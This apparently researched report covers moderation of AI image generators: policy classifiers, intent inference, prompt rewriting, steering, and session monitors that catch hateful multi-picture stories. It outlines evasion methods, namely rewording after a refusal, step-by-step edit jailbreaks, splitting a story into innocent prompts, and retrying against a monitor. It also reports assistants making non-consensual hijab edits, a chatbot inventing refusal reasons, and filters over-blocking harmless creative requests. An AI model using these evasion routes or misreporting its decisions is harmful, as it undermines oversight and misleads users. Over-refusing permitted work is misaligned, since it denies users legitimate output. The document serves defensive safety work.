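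Applying several policies at once is harder. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the two models classified 46.3% and 43.6% of texts correctly under every policy supplied. These figures understate the models' accuracy on individual policies, because one mistake makes the whole answer wrong. With five policies and independent errors, a model that was right 86% of the time on each would get all five right only 47% of the time. Even so, errors will accumulate in a service that relies on many rules at once.

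### When the rule protects the wrong thing

A guard model that follows its policy perfectly will still miss violations the policy does not cover. On October 1, 2026, the Guardian published a test in which the reporter Johana Bhuiyan asked four AI assistants to remove a hijab from a picture of a woman. SmarterArticles' *Unveiled by a Prompt* (2026) gives a detailed account. ChatGPT and Grok made the edit. Gemini first refused because the woman had not consented, but uncovered her hair after a differently worded request. Claude, which could not edit images, replied that it would not make such an edit anyway. ChatGPT also removed a Sikh man's turban and a nun's habit.

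Yet ChatGPT and Grok both refused to remove a woman's dress. ChatGPT's explanation was that removing a hijab changes a head covering, while removing a dress exposes the body. Grok called the hijab edit "a relatively straightforward clothing/hair change".

These answers are consistent with a rule about exposed skin or sexual content. Such a rule catches undressing but can miss the removal of a hijab, which a woman who wears one for religious reasons may also regard as a serious violation. The restriction X announced in January 2026, after users had asked Grok to undress women in photographs, had a similar gap. It covered edits that put real people in "revealing clothing such as bikinis" but did not mention head coverings.

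Adding hijabs, turbans and habits to a list of protected clothing would fix the cases in the test, but it would also block a woman who wanted to see herself without her own hijab. It would still miss edits that add a hijab, which expose no skin. WIRED reviewed 500 Grok images that month and found that in about 5% of them, users had either removed a woman's religious or cultural clothing or added it. A rule against changing a real person's religious dress without that person's consent covers both edits and leaves users free to design costumes for invented characters.

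The Guardian's picture was AI-generated, so the test harmed no one, and a consent rule would allow the edit if the system knew the woman did not exist. A few requests by one reporter also don't show how often the assistants would comply. But the contrast between the two garments and the assistants' explanations are good evidence of what their rules protect.

Some systems remove hijabs from photos without being asked. *AI algorithms have anti-Muslim biases* (2026), a letter to the newspaper Dawn by a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, reported that 22 of 25 paid image and headshot services removed the hijab from uploaded photos. A rule that judges only the user's request can't prevent this, because the request may be innocent.

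### The case for fixed rules

Fixed rules are easier to learn than contextual judgment, and an operator can explain exactly why a fixed rule blocked something. A guard model can write out its reasoning, but OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning may contain invented material, including language that does not match the policy. An operator therefore can't rely on that reasoning to explain the model's verdict.

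Users also can't get around a fixed rule by lying about the context. If a service makes exceptions for consent or education, dishonest users have a reason to claim that one applies. A service should refuse requests for sexual images of children whatever purpose the user claims, so considering context could only introduce mistakes.

Classifiers with fixed categories can also be cheaper and more accurate. According to OpenAI, those trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, which is slow and expensive to run on all content. An ordinary classifier may be the better choice for a stable rule with plenty of labeled examples.

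Flexible rules also give operators more room for abuse. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use Moderator for censorship, and they call for transparent policies and outside oversight. A fixed word list can censor too, but outsiders can inspect it more easily than a model's judgment.

Fixed rules repeat the same mistakes, such as blocking every nurse who needs a leaflet on breast self-examination. One compromise is to use models to establish the facts and a fixed rule to decide what follows from them. Song and colleagues used this method to label their test pictures. Three vision-language models answered factual questions, such as whether a picture showed a real weapon or a medical setting, and ordinary code applied each policy to the majority answers. All three models agreed on 97.5% of the answers.

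A live service could work the same way. If it wrongly blocked a picture, the operator could tell whether the error came from a model's answer or from the rule, and could apply a corrected rule to old cases without running the models again. But the operator would have to decide in advance which questions to ask. If none of them concerned religious dress, the service would miss the removal of a hijab, even if every answer was correct.

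## Judging indirect and ambiguous requests and choosing a response

Users send words, but the policy describes pictures, so before applying it a service has to work out which picture a request describes and what to do if the words could describe several.

A language model can handle a request in four steps:

1. Restate the request as a plain description of the picture.
2. List the plausible readings and estimate how likely each one is.
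3. Compare each reading with the policy.
4. Choose a response.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy*, quote a user who complained that ChatGPT's image generator blocked the word "headshot" in requests for portraits. The word can also mean a shot to the head. Suppose a service allows fictional violence but forbids graphic wounds and any violence against real people. A user asks for "a headshot of the sniper for my game", and the model lists three readings, with invented likelihoods:

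| Reading | What the picture would show | Under the policy | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portrait | The sniper's head and shoulders | Allowed | 85% |
| Action scene | The sniper fires and a distant figure falls | Allowed | 12% |
| Gory action scene | A close-up of the wound | Forbidden | 3% |

The forbidden reading is the least likely, so the service can draw the portrait. A keyword filter would block the request because of one word, and an embedding-based check would give all three readings a single score.

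Restating the request also helps when the request is indirect. If a user describes a cartoon hero's costume, hair and animal companion, a model that recognizes the character can name him in the restatement and then apply the policy as if the user had named him.

### Does it help to state the intent first?

The best evidence comes from text requests rather than image requests. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) collected 1,275 prompts that were difficult for other classifiers, with estimated probabilities of harm between 0.35 and 0.65. For each prompt, people wrote a sentence about what the user was trying to achieve and then labeled the prompt safe or harmful. Models trained to write the intent before the label did better than models trained to give only the label.

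The most accurate version was trained with reinforcement learning. It received no reward for a wrong label, and a larger reward for a right one if its stated intent matched the human description. The model has only 8 billion parameters, but it had the best average score on five outside benchmarks, ahead of GPT-5.4 and several larger guard models.

Just adding the four steps to a model's instructions may not give operators the same benefit. Ferrao and colleagues found no comparable gain from asking models to reason step by step. A model without special training also wrote statements of intent that were less similar to people's (0.50) than people's were to each other's (0.62, where 1 means the same meaning).

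More general instructions also have limits. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) finds that instructions mainly change how readily a model refuses, and affect how well it separates harmful requests from harmless ones less. Telling a model to "be careful" may therefore make it refuse more often without improving its judgment. In *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, Neumann, Turk and Overdorf (2026) argue that a written policy in the prompt cannot fully control a model's decisions.

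People also disagree about difficult prompts. In Ferrao and colleagues' data, agreement on whether a prompt was safe or harmful was 0.55, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If careful people often disagree about a request, a service needs more options than allowing or blocking it.

### Accuracy, delay and cost

Embedding-based checks are much faster than language models, and some of them reuse computation that the generator has to do anyway. *SafeGuider* (2025) takes one vector from the generator's text encoder, at the marker that ends the prompt, and passes it to a small classifier. *InGuard* also classifies prompts using the encoder's output, but sorts them into three grades so that the system can block unsafe prompts, modify risky ones and leave benign ones unchanged.

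On its developers' own benchmark of 10,000 prompts, InGuard reached a safety rate of 97.9% to 98.8% across five generators. It interfered with harmless requests 57.5% to 73.5% less than a conventional pair of prompt and image classifiers. These figures are for the whole system, which also checks the picture partway through generation. They cover only pornography, gore and five cartoon characters, so they don't show that embeddings can support rules about consent or purpose.

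*Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) independently tested older checks and found less encouraging results, using 2,216 harmful prompts from Zhang and colleagues' collection and 2,400 harmless prompts based on photo captions.

| Check | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| NSFW-T, a small text classifier | 71.6% | 15.6% |
| Latent Guard | 37.3% | 3.8% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool, text only | 30.0% | 0.2% |

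These checks missed some harmful prompts because they were not built to cover categories such as copyright. Their accuracy also varied with the user's dialect. Kim and colleagues had GPT-5.4 translate every prompt into five varieties of English. NSFW-T then flagged 43.8% of the harmless prompts in Chicano English and 32.4% in African American English. OpenAI's tool instead caught slightly fewer harmful prompts in most dialects. Typing errors that moved the embeddings just as far had almost no effect on NSFW-T's false alarms, so unfamiliar spelling alone doesn't explain the result.

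A language model that restates the picture in standard English might avoid this problem, but Kim and colleagues didn't test one. They also used machine translations that native speakers didn't check.

Using a language model to moderate prompts adds delay. In *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation*, presented at the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, Zhao, Chen and colleagues found that a system that rewrites prompts with small language models added between 0.6 and 2.5 seconds per prompt. Latent Guard needs about a millisecond. At 4 billion pictures a week, one extra second per picture would add about 127 years of computing time every week.

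A service can reduce the average delay by using the language model only when a fast check gives an uncertain result. If the fast check takes a millisecond, the language model takes a second and 5% of prompts need both, the average delay is about 51 milliseconds. However, the fast check may pass an indirectly worded prompt with high confidence, so the language model never receives it. Sending a random sample of the passed prompts to the language model would at least let the operator estimate how often this happens.

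### Six possible responses

The right response depends on which interpretations of the request the policy allows and how confidently the system can infer what the user means. The table applies the sniper game's policy to six requests.

| Response | Request | Why it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Generate | A headshot for a company website | Only one reading is plausible, and the policy allows it |
| Choose the harmless reading | A headshot of the sniper for a game | A portrait is the likeliest reading, and a wrong guess is easy to correct |
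| Ask a question | A headshot for a shooting-game tournament poster | A player's portrait and an action scene are both plausible |
| Rewrite the prompt | A headshot in a game, with a gory wound | The policy allows the scene but not the wound |
| Steer the generator | A comic-book sniper scoring a headshot | The request is acceptable, but the generator might add gore |
| Refuse with a reason | The user's real manager taking a headshot from a sniper | No acceptable version would keep the point of the request |

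If the system settles on the harmless reading of a request, it has to write that reading into the prompt it sends to the generator. Otherwise the choice is left to the generator, as it was when the Nano Banana auditors gave Google's generator a word with an everyday and a sexual meaning. The service should also tell the user which meaning it used, so that someone who wanted a different one, such as an action scene, can ask for it.

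### When to ask a question

Questions take up users' time, so a service shouldn't ask one about every ambiguity. Let $q$ be the probability that the likeliest reading is correct, $W$ the cost of a wrong picture and $C$ the cost of answering a question. If the answer would settle the matter, asking is worthwhile when

$$(1-q)W > C$$

Suppose a wrong picture wastes 30 seconds of the user's time and a question takes 6. The service should then ask only if $q$ is below 80%. For the sniper, $q$ is 85%, so guessing would waste 4.5 seconds on average and the service should draw the portrait. For the tournament poster, $q$ might be 60%, so guessing would waste 12 seconds on average and asking is better. This calculation covers only convenience and assumes that the policy allows the guessed reading.

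Researchers have built image systems that ask questions, mainly to give users the pictures they want. The agent in *Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty* (2024) estimates how likely each object is to appear in the picture and how important it is to ask about it, then looks for the most informative question. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) includes a separate decision about whether to ask anything more. When the questions end, its model writes a full description and fills any gaps with the most likely choices.

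The most informative question about what image a user wants may concern the background or art style, which rarely affects moderation. One set of instructions in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* limits questions to requests that are ambiguous in a way that matters for safety. The model should ask one question about such a request, but answer clearly safe requests and refuse clearly harmful ones without asking.

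Asking what a picture should show is more useful than asking what it is for. A user who says they want a portrait gets a portrait, so lying about the content gains them nothing. But if a user says a fake news photo is for a media-literacy class, the service has to trust the answer, and the picture is the same whether or not the claim is true.

### Rewriting the prompt

Zhao and colleagues' system, VALOR, combines several kinds of detection with a language model that rewrites prompts. It first applies a keyword list and compares the prompt's embedding with a set of unsafe phrases. A third check detects unacceptable combinations of places and acts, such as pole dancing in a parliament, and flags a prompt only if it is close to both a listed place and a listed act.

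VALOR also uses a grammar parser to find prompts that prohibit something unsafe, such as the paper's example "naked running is forbidden". Image generators handle negation poorly and may draw the forbidden act.

If any check flags the prompt, VALOR's language model rewrites it, following different instructions for explicit content, unacceptable combinations and prohibitions. The new prompt must pass another safety check. If the picture is still unsafe, VALOR generates it again with instructions to use an illustration style.

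The table shows the results of removing parts of the system. The test used 412 prompts, about 63% of them unsafe, and focused on unacceptable combinations.

| Version | Accuracy | Harmless prompts flagged | Unsafe prompts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 90.5% | 6.5% | 11.2% |
| No keyword list | 88.8% | 7.2% | 13.5% |
| No comparison with unsafe phrases | 87.9% | 4.6% | 16.6% |
| No combination check | 88.8% | 8.5% | 12.7% |
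| Rewrite every prompt | 62.9% | 100% | 0% |

Removing any one check lowered accuracy by only 1.7 to 2.6 points, or about 7 to 11 prompts, so the test is too small to rank the checks with confidence. Elsewhere, the paper reports different results, 93.4% accuracy and no false alarms, for what appears to be the same setup.

It is also unclear how much the language model contributes to detection. In the paper's formal description, it only rewrites prompts that the other parts have flagged. But on the test of prohibitions, the system missed about a third of the relevant prompts with the smallest language model and at most 8% with each of the other three. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the small model's weaker understanding, which implies that the language model does affect detection.

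For sexual prompts from the I2P collection, VALOR raised the share of safe pictures from 67.9% to 92.7%. An older method that erases concepts from the generator reached 92.9%, but VALOR's pictures matched the prompts better and contained less nudity by a separate measure. The evidence on unacceptable combinations is weaker. Most of those prompts were unsafe, yet the image checker rated at least 84.9% of the resulting pictures safe even without moderation. Either the generators didn't draw the unsafe combinations or the checker missed them.

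Rewriting can also damage legitimate requests. VALOR's instructions for explicit content forbid words such as "suicide" and "drug" in the rewritten prompt, so a poster for a suicide-prevention charity could lose its subject without the user knowing why. A service that rewrites a prompt should explain what it changed, for example that it kept the sniper scene but removed the wound.

*Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) uses the generated picture to decide whether to rewrite the prompt. A vision-language model receives both and either keeps the prompt or changes it. In one example from the model's instructions, "A cute puppy" has produced a violent scene, and the new prompt puts the puppy in a park. This method can correct problems that were not in the user's words, but every correction requires generating another picture.

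### Steering the generator with PromptGuard

Steering changes the numbers that the generator receives without changing the user's words. *PromptGuard* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this by adding a soft prompt to the end of every prompt. A soft prompt is a vector that functions like a word but doesn't correspond to any real one.

To train the vector, the researchers generated pictures from 789 harmful prompts and edited each picture to remove the harmful part while keeping the rest. They then added noise to both versions and had the generator try to remove it, with the soft prompt in place. In simplified form, training minimizes

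$$L = (1-\lambda)E_{\text{safe}} - \lambda E_{\text{unsafe}}$$

where $E_{\text{safe}}$ and $E_{\text{unsafe}}$ are the generator's errors on the edited and original pictures. The vector therefore makes the generator better at producing the safe version and worse at producing the unsafe one. Another 200 harmless prompts teach it to leave ordinary pictures alone. Only the vector changes during training, and the generator's weights stay the same.

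The researchers trained separate vectors for sexual, violent, political and disturbing content, and used all four together. They compared PromptGuard with eight alternatives, including the unprotected generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4. They measured the share of unsafe pictures with a multi-category classifier and with LlavaGuard, a vision-language model. A higher match score means that harmless pictures fit their prompts better.

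| Method | How it works | Unsafe (classifier) | Unsafe (LlavaGuard) | Match score | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | No protection | 39.21% | 38.46% | 26.52 | 1.38 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Trained on filtered pictures | 34.50% | 29.73% | 26.28 | 2.51 |
| UCE | Edits the generator's weights | 12.54% | 14.00% | 25.35 | 6.03 |
| SafeGen | Edits the generator's weights | 23.92% | 20.88% | 26.56 | 1.41 |
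| Safety Filter | Checks the finished picture | 22.34% | 21.92% | 26.46 | 1.39 |
| SLD Strong | Steers each generation step | 24.92% | 18.21% | 24.97 | 6.70 |
| SLD Max | Steers each step more strongly | 22.92% | 15.63% | 24.31 | 7.06 |
| POSI | Rewrites with a language model | 27.88% | 22.67% | 25.00 | 6.15 |
| PromptGuard | Adds a soft prompt | 5.84% | 6.18% | 25.96 | 1.39 |

PromptGuard had the lowest unsafe ratio under both judges. The paper's averages for UCE and SafeGen under the first judge are higher than their category results imply. The corrected averages would be about 11.9% for UCE and 21.6% for SafeGen, which would move SafeGen ahead of the Safety Filter and SLD Max but leave PromptGuard first and UCE second. PromptGuard did worst on political content, where the classifier labeled 12.17% of pictures unsafe. Yuan and colleagues did not run a large human evaluation, so any errors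 the two judges share would affect the results.

The paper describes PromptGuard as 3.8 times faster on average than four earlier moderation methods. PromptGuard takes as long as the Safety Filter and is 4.4 to 5.1 times faster than the other three.

### What steering does to harmless pictures

Yuan and colleagues found only a small loss of quality, with the match score falling from 26.52 to 25.96. But a strong soft prompt can reduce quality more. When they increased $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.7 for sexual content, the share of unsafe pictures fell from 38.5% to 3.5%, but the match score for harmless pictures dropped to 23.84.

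Kim and colleagues found much more damage in their independent test. By their measure, PromptGuard seriously distorted about 20% of harmless pictures for prompts in standard English, and 40% to 50% for the same prompts in dialect. They counted a picture as distorted if its similarity to the prompt fell by more than 0.1 (10 points on the table's scale). They acknowledge that this measure is rough, because a change of style or layout can also lower the similarity.

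The two results are hard to reconcile. If a fifth of pictures lost more than 10 points each, the average would fall by more than 2 points unless other pictures improved. Yuan and colleagues measured a fall of only about 0.6 points. The teams used different prompts, which may explain part of the gap. An operator considering PromptGuard should test it on harmless requests from its own users.

SLD, which steers the picture during generation, distorted only about 1% of harmless pictures in Kim and colleagues' test but left most of the harmful ones unsafe.

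One way to protect harmless pictures is to steer only when a classifier has flagged the prompt, as SafeGuider and InGuard do. InGuard estimates which words in a risky prompt carry the problem by replacing each one in turn and encoding the prompt again. It then mixes each word's original embedding $p$ with a version $\hat{p}$ from which it has removed the forbidden concepts:

$$\tilde{p} = (1-\gamma)p + \gamma\hat{p}$$

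The number $\gamma$ is close to 1 for words that seem to make the prompt harmful and close to 0 for the others. Prompts that the classifier grades as benign skip this step, including harmful ones that it misgrades.

All these methods require access to the generator's internals. The company that runs the generator has this access, but a company that rents it through an ordinary interface can usually send only text and pictures, so it can't insert a vector after the text encoder has started running. Steering also offers little protection when people download a generator and run it themselves, because they can remove the added vector.

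### What users experience when a service refuses

Gao and colleagues at the University of Chicago studied moderation from the user's perspective. They read the policies of 14 online tools that generate text or images, then collected 5,185 Reddit posts with words such as "blocked" and "filter". They kept the 1,123 posts that discussed moderation of creative work and randomly sampled 130 of them, with 3,839 comments. At least two researchers coded each post.

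Users generally reported that the tools blocked plainly malicious requests, and some were grateful for it. But in discussions of five of the six tools, users also described harmless requests that failed. Complaints about inconsistency were equally widespread. One user found that Microsoft's image generator blocked a picture of Batman and Catwoman getting married but allowed the same scene with Nightwing and Starfire, two other comic-book heroes.

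Many refusals contained only a general notice about a policy violation. Asking for a reason often made things worse, because the chatbot had no record of why the filter had acted and sometimes invented an explanation. When the filter blocked one of four pencil sketches of foxes that a user had requested, ChatGPT replied that it didn't know why.

Some users repeatedly rewrote a message to guess which word had triggered the filter, and one stopped using the image generator for fear of arbitrary warnings. Appeals offered little help. Only five of the 14 tools clearly described an appeal process outside the courts, and most of those processes covered account restrictions rather than blocked images. One user waited five months to recover an account.

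The study can't show how common these problems are, since people with complaints are more likely to post. The posts also date from October 2024 or earlier, and the tools have changed since then. *Understanding the Challenges and Opportunities of Generative AI Apps* (2025), a separate analysis of app reviews, found a similar balance of opinion. Of the reviews that discussed content policies, 55% expressed dissatisfaction and 28% were positive, while 6% complained that moderation blocked too little. Reviewers also choose whether to write, so these figures can't show how common dissatisfaction is among all users.

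The University of Chicago's summary of the study recommends giving users more useful feedback when refusing requests, warning them instead of blocking requests where possible, and publishing the rules, including lists of banned terms.

### Does explaining a refusal help abusers?

If a refusal message names the word or score that triggered it, an abuser can see what to change in the next attempt. Publishing a list of banned words has the same drawback. A service that relies on a keyword filter therefore has good reason to keep these details private.

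Users still learn something from a vague refusal, because they can see whether each attempt worked. The people in Gao and colleagues' study were already using trial and error to find trigger words. A determined abuser will probably keep trying longer than someone who needs one picture for a school poster, so withholding every explanation may deter more honest users than dishonest ones.

A service can explain which rule applies without revealing how it detects violations. For the picture of the user's manager, it could say that it doesn't show real people being shot, and offer to draw an invented character. This tells an abuser nothing beyond the public policy. Explaining the rule is also safer with context-aware moderation than with a keyword filter, since changing a word doesn't help if the picture would still break the rule.

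The explanation for a refusal has to come from the check that made the decision. When a check blocks a request, it can record the rule it applied, and the service can display a message written in advance for that rule. This avoids invented explanations and gives the user something specific to appeal. For requests for sexual images of children, it is better to give a short, fixed refusal that doesn't suggest how to change the request.

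Gao and colleagues did not measure whether explaining refusals leads to more successful abuse. An operator could test this by giving specific reasons to a random half of the users it refuses and general notices to the rest. It could then compare how many users in each group later obtain a prohibited image and how many with harmless requests give up.

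## Following intent across a conversation

A harmless session and a harmful one can end with the same words, so even careful interpretation of the latest request can't distinguish them. A session monitor also receives the earlier turns. It checks the conversation so far before each new picture, so it can stop a session partway through.

### How a session monitor works

The monitor runs between the user and the generator. For each new request, it takes four steps:

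1. Collect the session's prompts in order, with the uploaded and generated pictures.
2. Work out what the next picture would show and how it would relate to the earlier ones.
3. Compare the result with the policy.
4. Pass the request to the generator or stop it.

A user might start with a cartoon of a flooded street in a real town and make it more lifelike with each message. The early requests pass because nobody would mistake the cartoon for a news photograph. When the user finally asks for softer light, the monitor can use the town's name and all the earlier changes to restate the request as a realistic picture of a flood in that town, which the policy forbids. Unlike a running total of message scores, the monitor can also detect when a session is becoming safer.

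A moderation model's input needs to show who wrote each message and which picture it refers to. *LLaVAShield* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard model for conversations that include pictures. The model receives a list of turns, each marked "user" or "assistant", with the pictures numbered in order, and a set of policies that the operator can switch on or off. It returns separate verdicts on the user and the assistant, each with the policy violated and a reason.

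An early defense, "Think-Twice" prompting, had the image system itself judge safety. It comes from *Chain-of-Jailbreak Attack for Image Generation Models via Editing Step by Step* (2024), the experiment with step-by-step edits that the Nano Banana audit cites. An added instruction told the system to describe the coming picture and decide whether it was safe before generating it. In the paper's tests, asking only for the description stopped up to 55% of cases, but the results varied between models. Asking for both the description and the decision worked best on every model.

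Later evidence supports using a separate judge. Leng and colleagues asked one of Google's image generators to classify 100 sets of pictures as hateful or safe. It often produced or edited a picture instead of answering, and its accuracy was only 68%, with missing answers counted as errors. An operator can also use the same separate judge with several generators.

### Full history, summary or excerpts

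*When Memory Becomes a Vulnerability* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes three forms in which conversational image services store earlier turns. A monitor can use any of them.

| Stored form | What the judge receives | Computing cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Every turn | Grows with each turn | Irrelevant turns can hide the important ones |
| Summary | A short text that a language model updates after each turn | One extra model call per turn, then a short input | The summary may omit a detail that matters |
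| Retrieved excerpts | The past turns most similar to the new request | A search, then a short input | An important turn may not resemble the new request |

Full history becomes expensive because the monitor judges the early turns again and again. If each turn adds $k$ tokens, judging the full history before every picture in a session of $T$ turns requires the model to process

$$k(1 + 2 + \dots + T) = \frac{kT(T+1)}{2}$$

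tokens. With 1,000 tokens per turn, a 20-turn session requires 210,000 tokens, compared with 20,000 for judging each turn alone. Reusing the computation from earlier turns can avoid much of this cost.

A summary takes less computation to check than the full conversation, but its contents depend on its purpose. DALL·E 3, according to Zhao, Liu and colleagues, generates pictures from a summary of the conversation. A monitor for such a system should receive that summary, because it determines the picture. But a summary written for a generator describes what to draw and may leave out why the user wants it. If the user mentioned ten turns ago that the flood picture was meant to fool the neighbors, the summary could omit that remark. A summary for moderation needs its own instructions to keep the facts that the policy depends on, such as real names, ages, consent and stated purposes.

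Retrieved excerpts are poorly suited to catching gradual escalation. A request for softer light has little in common with the message that named the town, so a similarity search may not return that message.

Pictures are also hard to summarize in words. Leng and colleagues kept the user's uploaded picture in the judge's input at every turn, so the judge could compare each new instruction with the picture itself.

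The forms also differ in how much private information the service has to keep. A full history may include photos of people who never agreed to their use. Retrieval sends less to the judge, but the service must still store every turn it might search. A summary lets the operator delete the originals, but even a short one can reveal someone's health or religion.

Deleting everything when the session ends protects users' privacy best, but it leaves no evidence for an appeal. One compromise is to keep only the sessions that the monitor stopped, and only until the deadline for appeals. If each session is deleted, the monitor also can't connect it with the user's next one. Connecting sessions would require the service to keep far more information about everyone.

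### When more history makes a detector worse

Giving a detector more of the conversation doesn't always make it more accurate. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reviews earlier findings that language models can accept more text than they can use effectively, and that mistakes in their replies can carry into later ones.

Some guard models have the same problem. In *Conf-Guard*, Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026) tested a small version of Llama Guard 3 on text conversations with and without the earlier turns. They set its threshold so that it stopped 5% of harmless conversations. Adding the earlier turns made it miss more attacks in 9 of 12 tests. In one of them, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 22.6% to 60.6%. In the other three tests, which all used attacks written by people, the model improved slightly.

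Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* using GradSafe, a detector that relies on a language model's internals. GradSafe pairs a prompt with the reply "Sure" and calculates how the model's weights would have to change to make that reply more likely. It then measures how closely this change resembles the change for known unsafe prompts.

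Sheta and colleagues compared 537 attacks written by people with 2,000 real chats that they treated as harmless. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, GradSafe scored 0.810 at separating the two groups when it judged each user message alone and used the highest result. The score fell to 0.761 when it judged three messages at a time and 0.738 when it judged all the user's messages together. Sheta and colleagues attribute the decline to harmless messages diluting the signal from the few that matter.

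With another language model, the full history gave the best result, but only 0.591. The best amount of history seems to depend on the detector, so an operator has to test it. Both studies used text chat and fairly small models, and a stronger model might make better use of a long conversation.

### Hateful stories made from innocent pictures

The most detailed evidence on session monitors for image generation comes from Leng and colleagues' study of hateful picture stories, published in August 2026. They begin with a Nazi children's book from 1936. In one picture, a prosperous couple consults a thin Jewish lawyer. In a later one, the couple is poor and the lawyer is fat and rich. Each picture shows a fairly ordinary scene, but together they portray the lawyer as having ruined his clients.

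To find modern examples, the researchers collected 4,151 posts from a politics board on the website 4chan over two weeks in March 2026. Two people independently selected posts that told a story in at least two steps and conveyed something harmful about a group, which yielded 64 stories. The researchers excluded nine that involved the sexual exploitation of children, leaving 55.

They rewrote each story as two to five prompts, none of which openly asked for hateful content. Combining the stories with two languages (English and Chinese) and three visual styles gave 330 configurations. They ran each configuration three times on each of five conversational image generators from Google and OpenAI, for 4,950 sessions. If a generator refused a prompt, they sent it once more.

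The generators completed 4,717 of the stories. Only 2.2% to 6.2% of sessions failed, depending on the model, and those failures include technical errors as well as refusals. Human reviewers judged 80.4% to 99.0% of the completed stories hateful. The first two reviewers agreed on 95.2% of the stories, and a third settled the rest.

Gemini 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5 had the lowest rates, 80.4% and 82.9%, because they were worse at writing Chinese text, not because they had better safeguards. Both produced hateful stories at least 96.9% of the time in English but only about 65% of the time in Chinese. Many of the Chinese stories depended on a sign or speech bubble, and these models often garbled the text. The newer models could write it correctly, so they completed more of the hateful stories.

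### Which detectors recognized the stories

Leng and colleagues then tested whether detectors could recognize the finished stories, using 969 hateful sets of pictures and 990 harmless ones. Each harmless story kept the form and much of the content of a hateful one but changed the details that gave the original its hateful meaning, so a detector couldn't succeed just by flagging certain people or places.

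Some detectors accept only one image, so the researchers joined the panels into one for them. Others received the panels separately, in order. The table lists each existing detector's better result, then the results of the researchers' own methods.

| Detector | Input | Hateful stories caught | Harmless stories flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | Joined | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Separate | 1.4% | 0.0% |
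| OpenAI's moderation tool | Joined | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Separate | 25.9% | 0.4% |
| Q16, an image-safety classifier | Joined | 34.9% | 8.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Joined | 51.5% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Separate | 67.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, describing first | Separate | 76.6% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B with extra training | Separate | 78.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, describing first | Joined | 80.2% | 0.3% |

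The specialized safety models caught at most 34.9% of the hateful stories, and the best general-purpose model caught 67.5%. The test used small, cheap general-purpose models, so today's strongest models would probably do better.

Asking Gemini to describe the whole story before judging it raised recall on the joined pictures from 66.7% to 80.2% and cut the false-positive rate from 3.1% to 0.3%. Think-Twice prompting also makes the model describe what the pictures show before it decides.

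Qwen's extra training used 200 hateful and 200 harmless sets. Some of these were different versions of stories in the test, but its recall was nearly as high, at 76.7%, on stories not in its training data.

### Stopping a story before it is finished

The researchers' session monitor outperformed every detector that judged finished stories. Before each picture, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite checked all the prompts so far for hateful intent. The first "hateful" verdict blocked the request and ended the session.

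The researchers tested this monitor on 220 sequences of prompts, half of them hateful. It caught 107 of the 110 hateful sequences, a recall of 97.3%, and stopped two of the 110 harmless ones, a false-positive rate of 1.82%. The paper reports the monitor's precision as 97.7%, but 107 correct alarms and two false ones give 98.2%. The monitor's accuracy was 97.7%, so the researchers may have copied that figure into the wrong column.

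In another test, the user supplied the first picture and continued with prompts. This is harder because the picture may contain information that isn't in the text. The monitor received the picture along with the prompts and caught 92.6% of the 969 hateful stories, with no false alarms on the 990 harmless ones.

Leng and colleagues don't report how early the monitor stopped the sessions. If it stops a session just before the last panel, the system doesn't complete the story, but the user already has the earlier panels and could make the last one elsewhere. An operator would need to know how often this happens.

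It is also unclear how much of the monitor's success came from following the conversation. The same Gemini model caught 67.5% of the stories from finished pictures, but prompts are easier to judge because they state in plain words what a character is doing or saying. A judge of finished pictures has to infer this from faces, actions and small lettering. The study doesn't test the same judge on one prompt at a time, which would have been a useful comparison. The low refusal rates do show that the services' own safeguards detected little wrong with the individual turns.

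The stories also had no more than five panels, and the monitor had to detect only one kind of harm. A live session might contain 40 turns of edits, abandoned ideas and changes of subject.

### Why another test found a much smaller benefit

Zhao, Liu and colleagues ran a standard moderation model over the stored history of a simulated image service. This reduced attack success only from 32.3% to 27.7% on one set of prompts and from 28.7% to 21.3% on another.

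The service already checked prompts and pictures, and the 32.3% consisted of attacks that had passed both checks, so these figures don't measure recall. The history check therefore had to catch the cases that were hardest for the other two. All three checks used moderation models from the same company, so they probably share blind spots.

The type of judge probably explains part of the gap. A moderation classifier scores content on fixed categories, but a language model can infer how one turn changes the meaning of another. In the hateful-story test, OpenAI's moderation tool caught 7.3% of the finished stories, while Gemini, used as a reasoning judge, caught about two thirds.

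The opponents were different too. Leng and colleagues wrote their stories in advance and didn't revise them in response to the monitor. The attacker in the other study could change a request after a refusal. Even a very good monitor is less effective against someone who keeps trying. Suppose each new version of a hateful story has an independent 2.7% chance of getting past the monitor, which is the miss rate in Leng and colleagues' test. The chance that at least one of 20 versions passes is

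$$1 - 0.973^{20} \approx 42\%$$

An attacker who learns from each refusal could do better than this, but a service that suspends accounts after repeated violations would allow fewer attempts.

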